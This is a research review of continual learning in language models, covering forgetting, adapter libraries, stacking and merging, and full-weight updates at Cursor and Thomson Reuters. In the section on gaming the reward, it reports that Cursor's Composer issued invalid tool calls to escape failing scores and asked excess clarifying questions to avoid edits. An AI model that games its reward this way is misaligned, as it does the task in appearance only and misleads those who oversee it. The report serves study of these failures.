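A language model's last step scores every token in the vocabulary by multiplying the model's internal signal by the output head, a matrix with one row for each token. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trace much of the forgetting in some kinds of training to the rows for tokens that rarely appear in the new data.

Suppose a model trains on Korean text. At each position, training raises the score of the correct token and lowers all the others. An English word that never appears gets only tiny downward pushes. Adam, the usual rule for turning gradients into training steps, divides each step by the gradient's recent size, so a tiny but consistent push becomes a full-sized step. As a result, the output matrix rows for English words drift steadily.

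LoRA normally leaves the output head frozen. With a rank-16 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, training on Korean raised the loss on older kinds of text by 0.121 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the right next token by about 11%. Training the output head as well raised the loss by 2.820 nats, 23 times as much, and lowered that probability by about 94%. Raising a constant in the Adam optimizer's formula, for the output head only, shrank the updates from the smallest gradients and removed 91% of this forgetting.

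Low rank still helped limit forgetting. Full training of TinyLlama with a frozen head, at the high learning rate that suits adapters, raised the loss by 5.13 nats, compared with 0.062 for LoRA. Han and colleagues tested only one rank, on two models. Where forgetting occurs also depends on the data. When they trained on English instructions, which introduce little new vocabulary, most of the forgetting occurred outside the head. An agent learning office procedures in English would probably benefit less from a frozen head than one learning a new language.

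The same change to Adam can also protect full training from forgetting. In seven settings, on models of up to 12 billion weights, it removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting, generally without slowing the new learning.

### Damage that task scores miss

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) found in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* that when a company trains an agent for a new job, testing whether it can do that job isn't enough. They took three models with about a billion weights or fewer and trained one rank-8 adapter on each through three tasks, with 500 examples per task: classifying statements by central banks, answering school science questions and doing arithmetic. After each stage, they tested the model on all three tasks and compared its next-token probabilities with the base model's on a fixed set of questions kept out of training.

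The fixed set revealed harmful changes that the task scores did not show. Training on arithmetic consistently caused the largest jump in KL divergence from the base model. Gemma drifted more than Qwen or Llama under the same training, so a sequence of tasks that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another.

Drift of this kind is a warning sign but doesn't measure damage directly. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that KL divergence alone did not fully predict what a 3-billion-weight Qwen model forgot. A fixed set of tests for old skills would be better evidence, but somebody has to decide in advance which skills to test.

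### Learning from the model's own answers

Several researchers argue that forgetting depends more on where the training examples come from than on how many weights training can change. Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just produced, as in most reinforcement learning. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is off-policy because the answers come from another source.

*RL's Razor* compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on maths, science and tool use, using a 3-billion-weight Qwen model and trying dozens of settings for each method. When both methods reached the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning had left older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had damaged them. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning barely harmed models' ability to follow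 instructions.

A small example shows why this might happen. Suppose a model answers a question with A 30% of the time and B 10% of the time, both correct, and is wrong the other 60%. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong score tends to remove the wrong answers and keep the correct ones in proportion, which gives 75% A and 25% B. Of all the answer distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, at 0.92. Training on demonstrations that all happen to use B would push the model to answer B every time, a divergence of 2.30. The model would then have learned the demonstrator's preference for B along with the task. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically, for a very simple model, that fitting such preferences can cause forgetting even when every demonstration is correct.

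The scoring itself does not seem essential. In *RL's Razor*, a model trained only on its own correct answers forgot roughly as little as one trained with full reinforcement learning. A toy network forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to what the network would have produced anyway.

Self-distillation applies this idea to demonstrations. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDFT, a method in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student generates an answer to a question. The teacher, which is the same model with a worked example in its context, gives its own probabilities for every token of that answer, and training moves the student towards those probabilities. On a tool-use task the model solved 42% of problems unaided and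 100% with the relevant example in its context, so the student could learn from the teacher. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than an ordinarily fine-tuned model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26.

With SDFT, a 7-billion-weight model learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn and kept each skill as it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, it lost each skill once the next stage began. SDFT needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a 3-billion-weight model, which was too weak to learn much from the examples in its context, but did better by four points at 7 billion weights and by seven at 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues say that the model still loses some earlier abilities, and that the method works poorly when a task requires a very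 different style of answer.

Replay takes fewer resources. It mixes some of the model's own answers to old tasks into the training data for new ones. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary training on a sequence of tasks lowered a Qwen model's scores on earlier tasks by 13.93 points on average. A 10% replay rate reduced that drop to 0.65 points, and a 1% rate reduced it to 2.29.

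*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) challenged the claim that on-policy learning is the key to retaining earlier skills. It repeated the comparison between SDFT and ordinary fine-tuning, but used lower learning rates and smaller batches for ordinary fine-tuning. When the new task was tool use, these gentler settings scored 1.03 percentage points lower on it, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, and kept 9.27 points more of the older abilities. Gentler fine-tuning also learned science and then tool use while keeping earlier skills about as well as SDFT.

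Earlier comparisons had often used the settings that scored best on the new task, which is how most people tune a model, but choosing settings this way can cause severe forgetting with either method. SDFT still tolerated a wider range of settings. That could matter a lot for an agent that has to learn unattended, since nobody would be there to rerun the training each time it forgot something.

### Why better training helps both sides

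If each lesson causes less forgetting, one adapter can take in more lessons before it needs replacing, which weakens the third premise. But the same methods also make full-weight updates safer, and forgetting is one of the costs that must be outweighed for the fourth premise to hold. *RL's Razor* reported good retention with full-rank weight changes, so developers don't need a small adapter to avoid forgetting. Better training therefore removes one reason to abandon adapters but also one reason to keep them, and it's hard to say which effect will be larger.

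The experiments give only modest support to the idea that interference will force agents to move beyond small adapters. A carelessly trained adapter can lose nearly everything it learned a few tasks earlier, but so can a carelessly trained full model. The best evidence that full training preserves earlier learning better comes from repeated merging on one small model. None of these retention tests went beyond ten tasks, but an agent might learn hundreds of things in a year. Even with good methods, small losses on each could add up.

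### Losing the ability to learn

Long training may also cause loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested for it in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the token tables. They trained each model on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each. After every cycle, they measured how quickly a temporary copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation.

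At first, practice with other languages made the larger models better at learning Vietnamese. Eventually every model got worse at it. The smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and an 83-million-weight model after the seventh. The point at which decline began roughly followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where T is the number of 5-billion-token stages and P is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Extended to larger models, the formula puts the start of decline at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion weights and 9 trillion for 7 billion. The first figure is close to earlier findings that billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. Three of the smaller models also declined when all the languages were mixed together throughout, so abrupt changes of task aren't necessary.

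An agent that trained on 20,000 tokens a day would need about 250,000 years to reach 1.8 trillion, so its own experience is unlikely to degrade its ability to learn. But the formula describes training all the weights, and nobody has established whether an adapter trained for years on a frozen base would lose that ability sooner. Developers who keep retraining the same base have more reason to worry, because some models with 7 or 8 billion weights were trained on more than 9 trillion tokens before release. Adapter experiments on such models show that they can still learn, and the formula gives only the point where a gradual decline begins.

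## Stacked, growing and merged adapters

An agent with one small adapter has to fit every lesson into the same few directions, where new lessons can damage old ones. The obvious remedy is to use more adapters. A developer can keep them in a library and pick one for each request, stack a new one on the old ones for each skill, or merge each finished adapter into the base and train a new one. All three let an agent keep learning through small, cheap training runs. A library leaves the divergence bound intact, but stacking and merging loosen it with every lesson unless the developer sets a limit.

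### A library with a router

Mind Lab's Macaron-V1, released in July 2026, is a working product of the first kind. The flagship version freezes GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion weights, and adds four rank-16 adapters that cover conversation, personal-assistant tasks, coding and building user interfaces (Mind Lab, *Macaron-V1*, 2026). When a message arrives, the model first runs with the conversation adapter and has up to 24 tokens to name the adapter that should handle it. The model then answers with that adapter and writes a short summary, which it can read on later turns when a different adapter is active.

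Mind Lab labels the adapters as 1 billion weights each, but its own count of the released files gives 7.69 billion per adapter, about 1% of the base. The base and four adapters hold 774.8 billion weights, whereas four copies of the base, each with one adapter merged in, would hold 2.976 trillion.

Only one adapter is active at a time, so two copies using different adapters differ by at most rank 32 in each matrix, and two copies using the same adapter don't differ at all. Adding a hundred more adapters would take up more storage but wouldn't raise that limit. A cap on each adapter's norm would also still work. The developer can easily undo a lesson by deleting its adapter.

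Routing, which includes choosing an adapter and writing the summary, took 1.51 seconds of an average 4.68-second turn. The model chose the correct adapter for 99.1% of 6,448 requests, but these came from the adapters' own training data, so the figure is weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar requests. On a set of simulated delivery tasks, routing made no measurable difference to the results.

Macaron-V1 beat plain GLM-5.2 on all ten benchmarks in Mind Lab's model card, *Macaron V1 Venti*. The gains ranged from 0.6 points on questions about software to 20.7 on Mind Lab's own test of interface building. Mind Lab didn't compare the four adapters with a single larger one trained on everything, so the scores don't show that keeping skills in separate adapters helps. The scores also cover only one release, and Mind Lab calls it an open question whether gains from continual learning compound. KrASIA's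 *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1* reports that the system can distil a user's accumulated data into a personal adapter and keep updating it. That would be learning on the job, but Mind Lab's report doesn't evaluate personal adapters.

Adapter libraries can be far larger than this. Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, counted over 2,300 public adapters for one version of Llama 2. Their router compares a request with examples of known tasks, finds the most similar tasks, and uses the adapters that scored best on them. With 48 adapters, it did about as well as always picking the adapter trained for the task. It remained competitive when choosing from a noisy collection of more than 1,500 instead.

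This router can also blend several adapters. The model computes

Wh + w₁Δ₁h + … + w_KΔ_Kh

where h is the input and the weights w are positive and add up to 1. The blended change can have rank Kr, so two copies that each blend four rank-6 adapters could differ by rank 48. The norm doesn't grow in the same way, because a weighted average of changes no larger than c is itself no larger than c. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) goes further and picks a different combination for each matrix and each query. A copy then has no single set of adapted weights to compare with another copy's, though the limit of 2Kr still holds for any pair of queries.

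Adapters depend on the base they were trained on. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) found public adapters that did not match the base version they were supposed to fit, and others that changed almost nothing. A company that replaces its base may have to retrain its whole library of adapters. *GRAFT* (2026), which adds an adapter to its library after every task, includes a method for reusing old adapters as a starting point on a different base.

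A library of adapters works best when jobs divide neatly into skills. If a user asks Macaron-V1 for a plan, some code and an interface in one message, the whole message goes to one adapter. Mind Lab is experimenting with splitting such requests, but a lesson that builds on several earlier ones would still need one adapter that contains them all, or a blend of adapters that happens to work.

### A stack that grows with each skill

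In a stack, all the adapters are active together, so after T skills the model uses W + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T. The best-known method, O-LoRA, freezes each finished adapter and trains the next one to avoid the directions already in use. The total change from T adapters of rank r can have rank Tr, and the difference between two copies with separate stacks can have rank 2Tr. Storage also grows in proportion to the number of skills (Qiao and Mahdavi, 2025, *Merge before Forget*).

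For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a stack of 128 rank-16 adapters holds 128 × 131,072 = 16,777,216 numbers, exactly as many as the matrix itself. At that size, the adapters also no longer limit the rank of the difference between two copies. For any square matrix, both thresholds fall at a total rank of half its width. Beyond that point each copy might as well store its own matrix, so it is reasonable to stop calling a growing adapter small there.

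An adapter does not have to grow automatically. *AROMA* (2025) describes one that grows by one rank at a time and stops when it meets a convergence test. Removing a skill cleanly is harder than with a library, because the model learned each later skill with the earlier adapters in place, and deleting one could disrupt the rest.

### Growth inside a fixed subspace

*Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more controlled kind of growth. Its method, Share, assumes that adapters for different tasks use many of the same directions. It keeps a common set of k directions for each side of the adapter, and for each task it stores only the coefficients for combining them.

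When a new task arrives, Share adds a few temporary directions and trains them. It then pools the new adapter with reconstructions of all the old ones, keeps only the k directions that best describe them all, and recalculates every task's coefficients for those k directions. With k = 32 and an effective rank of 8 per task, each task needs 2 × 32 × 8 = 512 coefficients for one matrix. An ordinary rank-16 adapter for a 4,096-wide matrix has 131,072 numbers.

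This gives a stronger bound than ordinary adapters do. Two copies working on different tasks differ by at most rank 16. If all copies use the same set of 32 directions, their changes stay within those directions however many copies there are, which ordinary adapters don't guarantee. If each copy revises its own set, only the rank-16 limit between pairs still holds.

The drawback is weaker learning. Kaushik and colleagues used Share to train RoBERTa on six language tasks in turn. No task ended more than about half a point below its best score, but the average was 78.69, against 83.43 for six separate adapters. On one task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, Share scored 68.38% and a separate adapter 86.76%. A model that always answered yes would get about 68%, so Share seems to have learned nothing there. Retraining the coefficients raised the average to 83.44, but this requires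 some data from the old tasks, which the basic method doesn't need.

A larger test merged public adapters for Mistral-7B into one Share model, 50 at a time. The tracked tasks kept at least 91% of the score they had when first added. On nine tasks unlike those in the collection, Share averaged 55.89, against 73.75 for dedicated adapters. A skill that lies mostly outside the k directions will be learned badly or crowd out something else, and an agent starting an unfamiliar job is likely to need such skills.

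Other methods merge each new adapter into a single existing adapter of the same rank, r. The base stays frozen, storage stays constant, and the difference between two copies' weights never exceeds rank 2r. Qiao and Mahdavi initialize each new adapter with perpendicular directions taken from the previous one, then merge it using a weight that depends on how many adapters came before.

Blending adapters is difficult because, as *Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) explains, many pairs of A and B give exactly the same product. In the simplest case, B = 1 with A = 2 and B = −1 with A = −2 both give 2. Averaging the Bs and the As separately gives 0 × 0, which erases an update that was identical in both adapters. The two adapters therefore have to be aligned before averaging.

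### Merging into the base and starting again

Merging adapters into the base model began as a way to train whole models with fewer computing resources. In *ReLoRA*, Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023) trained language models with up to 1.3 billion weights by merging a rank-128 adapter into the base every few thousand steps and starting a new one. Their 250-million-weight model reached a perplexity of 22.48, close to the 22.39 from full training and far better than the 36.60 from a single adapter.

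Most of that advantage came from ReLoRA's initial period of ordinary full training. A single adapter with the same head start reached a perplexity of 22.86. At 1.3 billion weights, the merging itself mattered more, with perplexities of 17.27 for ReLoRA, 18.23 for the single adapter with a head start, and 16.83 for full training.

The difficult part is the optimizer, Adam, which uses running averages of past gradients to set the direction and size of each step. After a merge, those averages still reflect the old adapter, so they push the new one in the same direction and it learns little new. Lialin and colleagues erased 99% of the averages at each restart, cut the learning rate to zero and raised it again over 50 to 100 steps. Each part was necessary. In a 130-million-weight model without the head start, merging alone didn't improve perplexity (34.25, against 34.17 for one adapter). Training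 broke down when they merged and erased the averages without lowering the learning rate, while all three together brought perplexity down to 29.77.

O'Neill, Kirkby and two colleagues at Baseten wanted to use merging for something closer to learning on the job. Their paper, *Write small, learn forever* (2025), starts from the fact that the gradient of a weight matrix for a single token has rank 1, because it is the product of two vectors, one for the input and one for how the loss responds to each output. A rank-1 adapter therefore restricts a single small step less than one might expect, and many such steps can add up to a complicated change.

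In this design, a server answers requests with an unmerged rank-1 adapter and trains it on the same processors, so a correction takes effect almost at once. When traffic is light, a spare copy of the model merges the adapter, passes a quick test and takes over. The server keeps a record of recent merges so it can subtract one that turns out badly. Merging is the slow step because it has to update every entry of every adapted matrix, while swapping an unmerged adapter takes almost no time.

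O'Neill and colleagues open by saying they no longer know whether LoRA is the right way to think about continual learning. They add that forgetting remains a problem and that, after merging, one base can no longer serve many customers by swapping adapters. They expect the method to suit a narrow job whose tasks stay much the same, such as writing clinical notes. They call the optimizer problem "probably the biggest engineering headache". They report no test of the full design.

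ReLoRA's results are another reason for caution. When Lialin and colleagues merged as often as every 100 steps but erased the optimizer's averages less often, perplexity got worse in both models they tested, rising from 17.36 to 17.80 in the larger one. In *Investigating ReLoRA* (2025), Weiss, Africa and colleagues found that repeated merging did worse than full training in models with 11 million and 66 million weights. It also worsened existing shortages of rank, which researchers had hoped it would relieve. They left out the head start and ran each model only once, so their results are only loosely comparable with the original ones. All these experiments trained models on general text, which is a different problem from adding one lesson at a time to a finished model.

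### A hundred lessons in a row

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*. They taught a model 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence, then tested it on all of them. In one condition they trained the same adapter throughout, and in another they merged the adapter into the base after each set. Some runs also used replay.

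On invented facts, the single adapter got 1.4% of the answers right by the end. Merging alone raised this to 3.0% and replay alone to 7.5%, but the two together reached 32.4%. The same pattern appeared with random symbols and with real facts. These results are the best evidence so far that one small adapter is poorly suited to storing a long series of lessons.

But the gain doesn't seem to require changing the base. When Zhang and colleagues replaced merging with O-LoRA's growing stack, retention was slightly better on two of the three datasets and lower on the third. The stack also preserved considerably more of the model's general ability on two datasets, though every method lost a lot of it. The gain may have come simply from using a fresh adapter for each lesson. The test also reused the exact training questions, so it measured recall of facts more than skill, and nobody has run the same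 comparison on 100 workplace skills.

### How rank grows

As with a stack, each merge adds at most r new directions, so the total change after T merges has rank at most Tr, capped at the width of the matrix. At one rank-1 merge every five hours, or 1,752 a year, the total change to a 4,096-wide matrix could reach full rank after 4,096 merges, or about 2.3 years. The difference between two copies that merge separately could reach full rank after 2,048 merges each, in about 14 months. O'Neill and colleagues imagine merging every few seconds when load allows. At one merge every ten seconds, 4,096 merges would take less than half a day.

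These are the earliest possible dates. If every merge changes the matrix in the same direction, the total is still rank 1 after a century. Real lessons presumably fall somewhere in between, and many of the directions may be so weak that they hardly count. This is why O'Neill and colleagues use stable rank, which ignores weak directions. They suggest that it grows at least roughly as

T / (1 + ρ(T − 1))

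where ρ is the largest overlap between any two updates. To measure overlap, they scale each update to norm 1, multiply matching entries and add up the results. When ρ is zero, the formula gives a stable rank of T.

Low overlap isn't enough to guarantee this. Write each rank-1 update as uvᵀ, where v is the input direction it responds to and u is the output direction it changes. The overlap between two updates is (u₁·u₂)(v₁·v₂), so it is zero whenever the output directions are at right angles, even if the input directions are identical. For example, take

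u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (0, 1) and v₁ = v₂ = (1, 0)

The first update puts a 1 in the top left corner of a 2 × 2 matrix, and the second puts a 1 in the bottom left. They don't overlap, but their sum has only one non-zero column, so its rank is 1. With T such updates, the sum is (u₁ + … + u_T)vᵀ, whose rank and stable rank are both 1, while the formula predicts T.

Stable rank grows as the formula predicts only if the updates add new directions on both the input and the output side. An agent that does one job all day may receive very similar internal signals, so its updates could plausibly share an input direction. The stable rank of a merged model may then grow much more slowly than one would expect from the number of merges.

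### How the size of the change grows

Merging also affects the norm of the total change, and here the worst case is easier to reach. Suppose each of T merges adds an update with Frobenius norm c. If all the updates point in the same direction, the total has norm Tc. If they are orthogonal, their squared norms add up, and the total has norm √T × c. If c is 0.1% of the original matrix's norm and merges happen every five hours, after a year the total change would be about 4% of that norm for orthogonal updates and about 175% for updates in the same direction.

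A small amount of agreement is enough to move the total well away from the first figure. If any two updates overlap by ρ on average, the total norm is

c × √(T + T(T − 1)ρ)

If merges overlapped by only 1% on average, a year of them would add up to 18% of the original norm. Over a long enough period, even a slight consistent tendency outweighs the random changes. Such a tendency could come from a user who always rewards the same habit, or from biased scoring.

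Two copies can differ from each other by twice as much as each differs from the base if their updates consistently oppose each other. If both copies keep learning the same lesson, they stay close to each other as they move away from the base, because their changes are largely the same.

The size of a merged change also affects performance. When Aharon and colleagues merged four public adapters into Llama-3.1-8B at full strength, the model's scores fell by 10.5 points on school maths problems and 18.3 on programming. Halving the strength of the merged change brought the scores back to within a standard error of the original model's.

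### Limits that would preserve the bound

The table compares the arrangements for one matrix after T lessons, assuming each adapter has rank r and norm at most c. For Share, p is the effective rank for one task. No rank can exceed the matrix's smaller dimension.

| Arrangement | Greatest rank between two copies | Greatest size of one copy's change | Storage | Undoing a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
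| Library, one adapter at a time | 2r | c | One adapter per lesson | Delete the adapter |
| Growing stack | 2rT | Tc | One adapter per lesson | Delete the adapter, though later ones may depend on it |
| Share | 2p | No built-in limit | One set of directions, plus a few coefficients per task | Restore an earlier saved version |
| Repeated merging into the base | 2rT | Tc | A full matrix per copy | Subtract a saved update, though later ones may depend on it |

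A developer could cap the rank of the total change at R, however many lessons it contains. After each merge, the software would compare the current matrix with the original, keep the R strongest directions of the difference and discard the others. Two copies would then differ in at most 2R directions, or 128 of 4,096 when R = 64. The model would lose whatever the discarded directions contained, which might include a rare but important skill.

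A merged model with such a limit is mathematically the same as the original base with one rank-R adapter. Keeping that adapter separate would let copies on a server share the base, and the developer could still remove the adapter. A company that wants to keep the limit therefore has little reason to merge, except to make the model run slightly faster.

Limiting the norm is more compatible with merging, but the limit has to apply to the total distance from the original base, because that total can still reach Tc if only each merge is limited. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When the Merge Coefficient Stops Mattering*, penalise large updates during training, which reduces interference between lessons but makes new ones somewhat harder to learn. Their penalty shrinks each update, so the total can still grow, but more slowly.

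A limit on the total change would keep its size bounded, but an agent near the limit would have to trade old skills against new ones. For example, if a merge took the total change to 12 when the limit was 10, the software could multiply the whole change by 10/12. This would weaken every earlier lesson by a sixth, along with the new one. Neither ReLoRA nor Baseten's design limits total rank or total norm.

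## Full-weight updates and retrained base models

Merging adapters combines many small changes into a large one, but some companies train all the weights directly. The clearest examples are Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news services. Each company trains one model and serves it to everybody, so its updates change the model from one version to the next but don't make copies diverge from each other.

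### Cursor's first experiment

Cursor began with Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and programmers accept some suggestions and ignore the rest. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor turned those reactions into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

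0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. Nearly all the improvement came from dropping suggestions they would have rejected.

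This training is on-policy, which means it requires user reactions to the current model's own suggestions. Cursor had to release each new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) to users before taking the next training step. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

By March 2026, Cursor was doing the same with Composer, its much larger coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Training then adjusts all the weights. Cursor runs its test suites on the new checkpoint to check for serious regressions and releases it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

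Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest but could add up if the cycle keeps producing them. Jackson and colleagues don't compare full training with an adapter trained on the same feedback. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters matched full training on scored maths problems, which suggests that an adapter might have done as well here.

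In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, gives another reason for changing all the weights. He compares a model to a storage drive with limited space, and wants to use all that space for software engineering inside Cursor so that a smaller, cheaper model can do the job. Cursor does most of this specialisation before release. It started Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated programming sessions.

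Real-time training comes last. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, calls it "the cherry on top", and Cassano calls it "pretty inefficient" at present. In a simulation, Cursor can let the model try one task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, but with a real user the model gets only one attempt. Failures in the product also annoy customers, rather than just wasting some computing time. And users won't give feedback on a model too weak to be useful, so this method can't train one from scratch.

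A full-weight update can be much smaller than the model, which makes it easier to send to servers. Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte, but each step of its reinforcement learning left many weights unchanged, so the compressed difference could be 20 times smaller, or about 50 gigabytes. A server paused for only about 30 seconds to load it. Cursor uses the same system for its real-time updates. A small file can still contain a high-rank change. For example, changing only the 4,096 diagonal entries of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, or 0.02% of the total, can change the matrix in every direction.

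### Two ways to game the reward

Composer twice learned to increase its reward without doing better work. To run a command or read a file, it has to issue a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating such attempts as failures.

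The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, so Composer could avoid making a bad edit by asking a question instead. It began to ask for clarification when an edit looked risky. Some of those questions were presumably useful, but the reward did not discourage asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward.

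Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users complain when their work isn't done. That is probably right for failures users can see, although it was monitoring that revealed the excess of questions. With pooling, a shared update gives a bad habit to everyone who uses the checkpoint, but data from so many users also make a change in the model's habits easier to detect.

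### Composer under new owners

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor added written feedback to the training. When the model called a tool that didn't exist, for instance, the software inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point. Cursor then trained the model towards the answer it would have given with the reminder. This is close to SDFT, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a worked example. It provides far more information than a single score for the whole session.

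By then, Cursor was also training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* reported that the next model would have no open-source base and would use ten to twenty times the computing power of earlier ones. This was probably Grok 4.5. A Cursor post quoted in NeuronFeed's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5, first model built with Cursor partnership* described Grok 4.5 as Cursor's first model for more than software engineering. SpaceX bought Cursor in August and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The editor still offers models from several companies. It is unclear whether the five-hour updates continue.

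### Why Thomson Reuters trained all the weights

Thomson Reuters first tried relatively simple tuning with LoRA adapters, which improved the targeted tasks, but the model's other abilities declined. The company then moved to full-weight training on a mixture of 200 billion tokens. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the lessons from Ben Lorica's conversation about the project with Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer.

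In *Thomson*, the project's technical report, Chen, Parker and colleagues give a somewhat different account of LoRA. They tested LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter training as ways to limit forgetting while training on the large mixture. Each reduced the damage to general abilities, but the model also learned less about law and the other target fields. After the remaining stages of training, none of these versions beat a model that had skipped the large mixture.

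The two accounts may describe different experiments, since simple tuning on a few tasks is very different from training on a broad corpus. Chen and colleagues also leave a comparison at equal compute for later. The capacity estimates suggest why a small adapter would struggle here. At one bit per token, Thomson's training mixture contains about 200 billion bits. At the 3.40 bits per weight measured for a rank-16 adapter, storing all of it would take about 59 billion weights, or 15% as many as Thomson's base has. Only a third of the mixture was private documents. Another third was rewritten from those documents, and the rest was general material to prevent forgetting. Storing the private third alone would still take about 20 billion weights.

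The company started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion weights. To restore what the large mixture had damaged, it blended the weights from before and after that training:

W_blend = W_before + m(W_after − W_before)

If m is 0.3, the blend keeps 30% of the change to every weight. Chen and colleagues call this merging, but it combines two full sets of weights, with no adapter. Merging reduces the size of the change without changing its rank. Training hard and then keeping a smaller share of the change worked better than training gently, for both new knowledge and old abilities. Preference training and reinforcement learning followed.

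The final model did better than its base in most areas:

| Area | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Legal work | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 |
| Following instructions | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |

Chen and colleagues name coding as the only area with mild forgetting, though factuality also fell by 2.5 points. The big improvement on long documents may come partly from how the base model handled the test, because an intermediate model called Snowdon, whose training aimed only to change the base's political values, already scored 74.6. Without long documents, the average gain across the general categories falls from 3.2 points to 0.9. Retaining general ability while gaining five points in law is still a good result, but it isn't strong evidence that the training improved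 the model everywhere.

Snowdon also shows that changing a model's conduct can take far less compute than adding knowledge. Its developers made rank-1 edits to selected matrices, followed by a short round of preference training. This moved the model by about 75 points on a 100-point scale of political realignment and took 210 GPU-hours, compared with 87,842 for the training that turned Snowdon into Thomson.

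### What it cost and how much work it does

Chen and colleagues put the final training run at under $450,000, about 1% of the roughly $40 million for the whole programme, which includes staff, legal experts and experiments. Repeating the run every month would cost up to $5.4 million a year, which a large company that already has the data, the tests and the team could afford. Preparing new material each time would add to the cost.

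Thomson handles 5 to 10% of the model use in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, according to Lorica. The model mostly does high-volume document analysis, such as reviewing contracts before a company takeover. CoCounsel still uses Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models for other work, so a specialised model can justify its cost without replacing the general ones. Lorica describes similar projects at ByteDance, Cisco, Reddit and C3 AI. At C3 AI, search alone had solved few coding tasks.

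These projects are stronger evidence for the fourth premise, that larger updates can be worth their cost, than for the first, that agents must learn skills in use. Thomson learned mainly from an archive and from expert-designed training before its release. SiliconANGLE reports that Thomson Reuters doesn't train the model on customer data, so it doesn't learn from a law firm's daily work. Cursor's model does learn from people at work, but the published gains from this are a few per cent.

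### One model for all users

Jackson and colleagues describe a single series of Composer checkpoints and no versions for individual users. If Cursor released a new checkpoint every five hours, it could change the weights 1,752 times a year while all the copies on its servers stayed identical to each other. An A/B test or a gradual release would put two versions in use at once, but only until Cursor settled on one.

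Pooling the feedback helps because users' reactions are a noisy guide to quality, and Cursor needs large batches of them to make progress. A company with a thousandth of Cursor's traffic would need 5,000 hours, or about seven months, to collect as much feedback as Cursor gets from all its users in five hours. Full-weight training on one person's reactions would be even slower.

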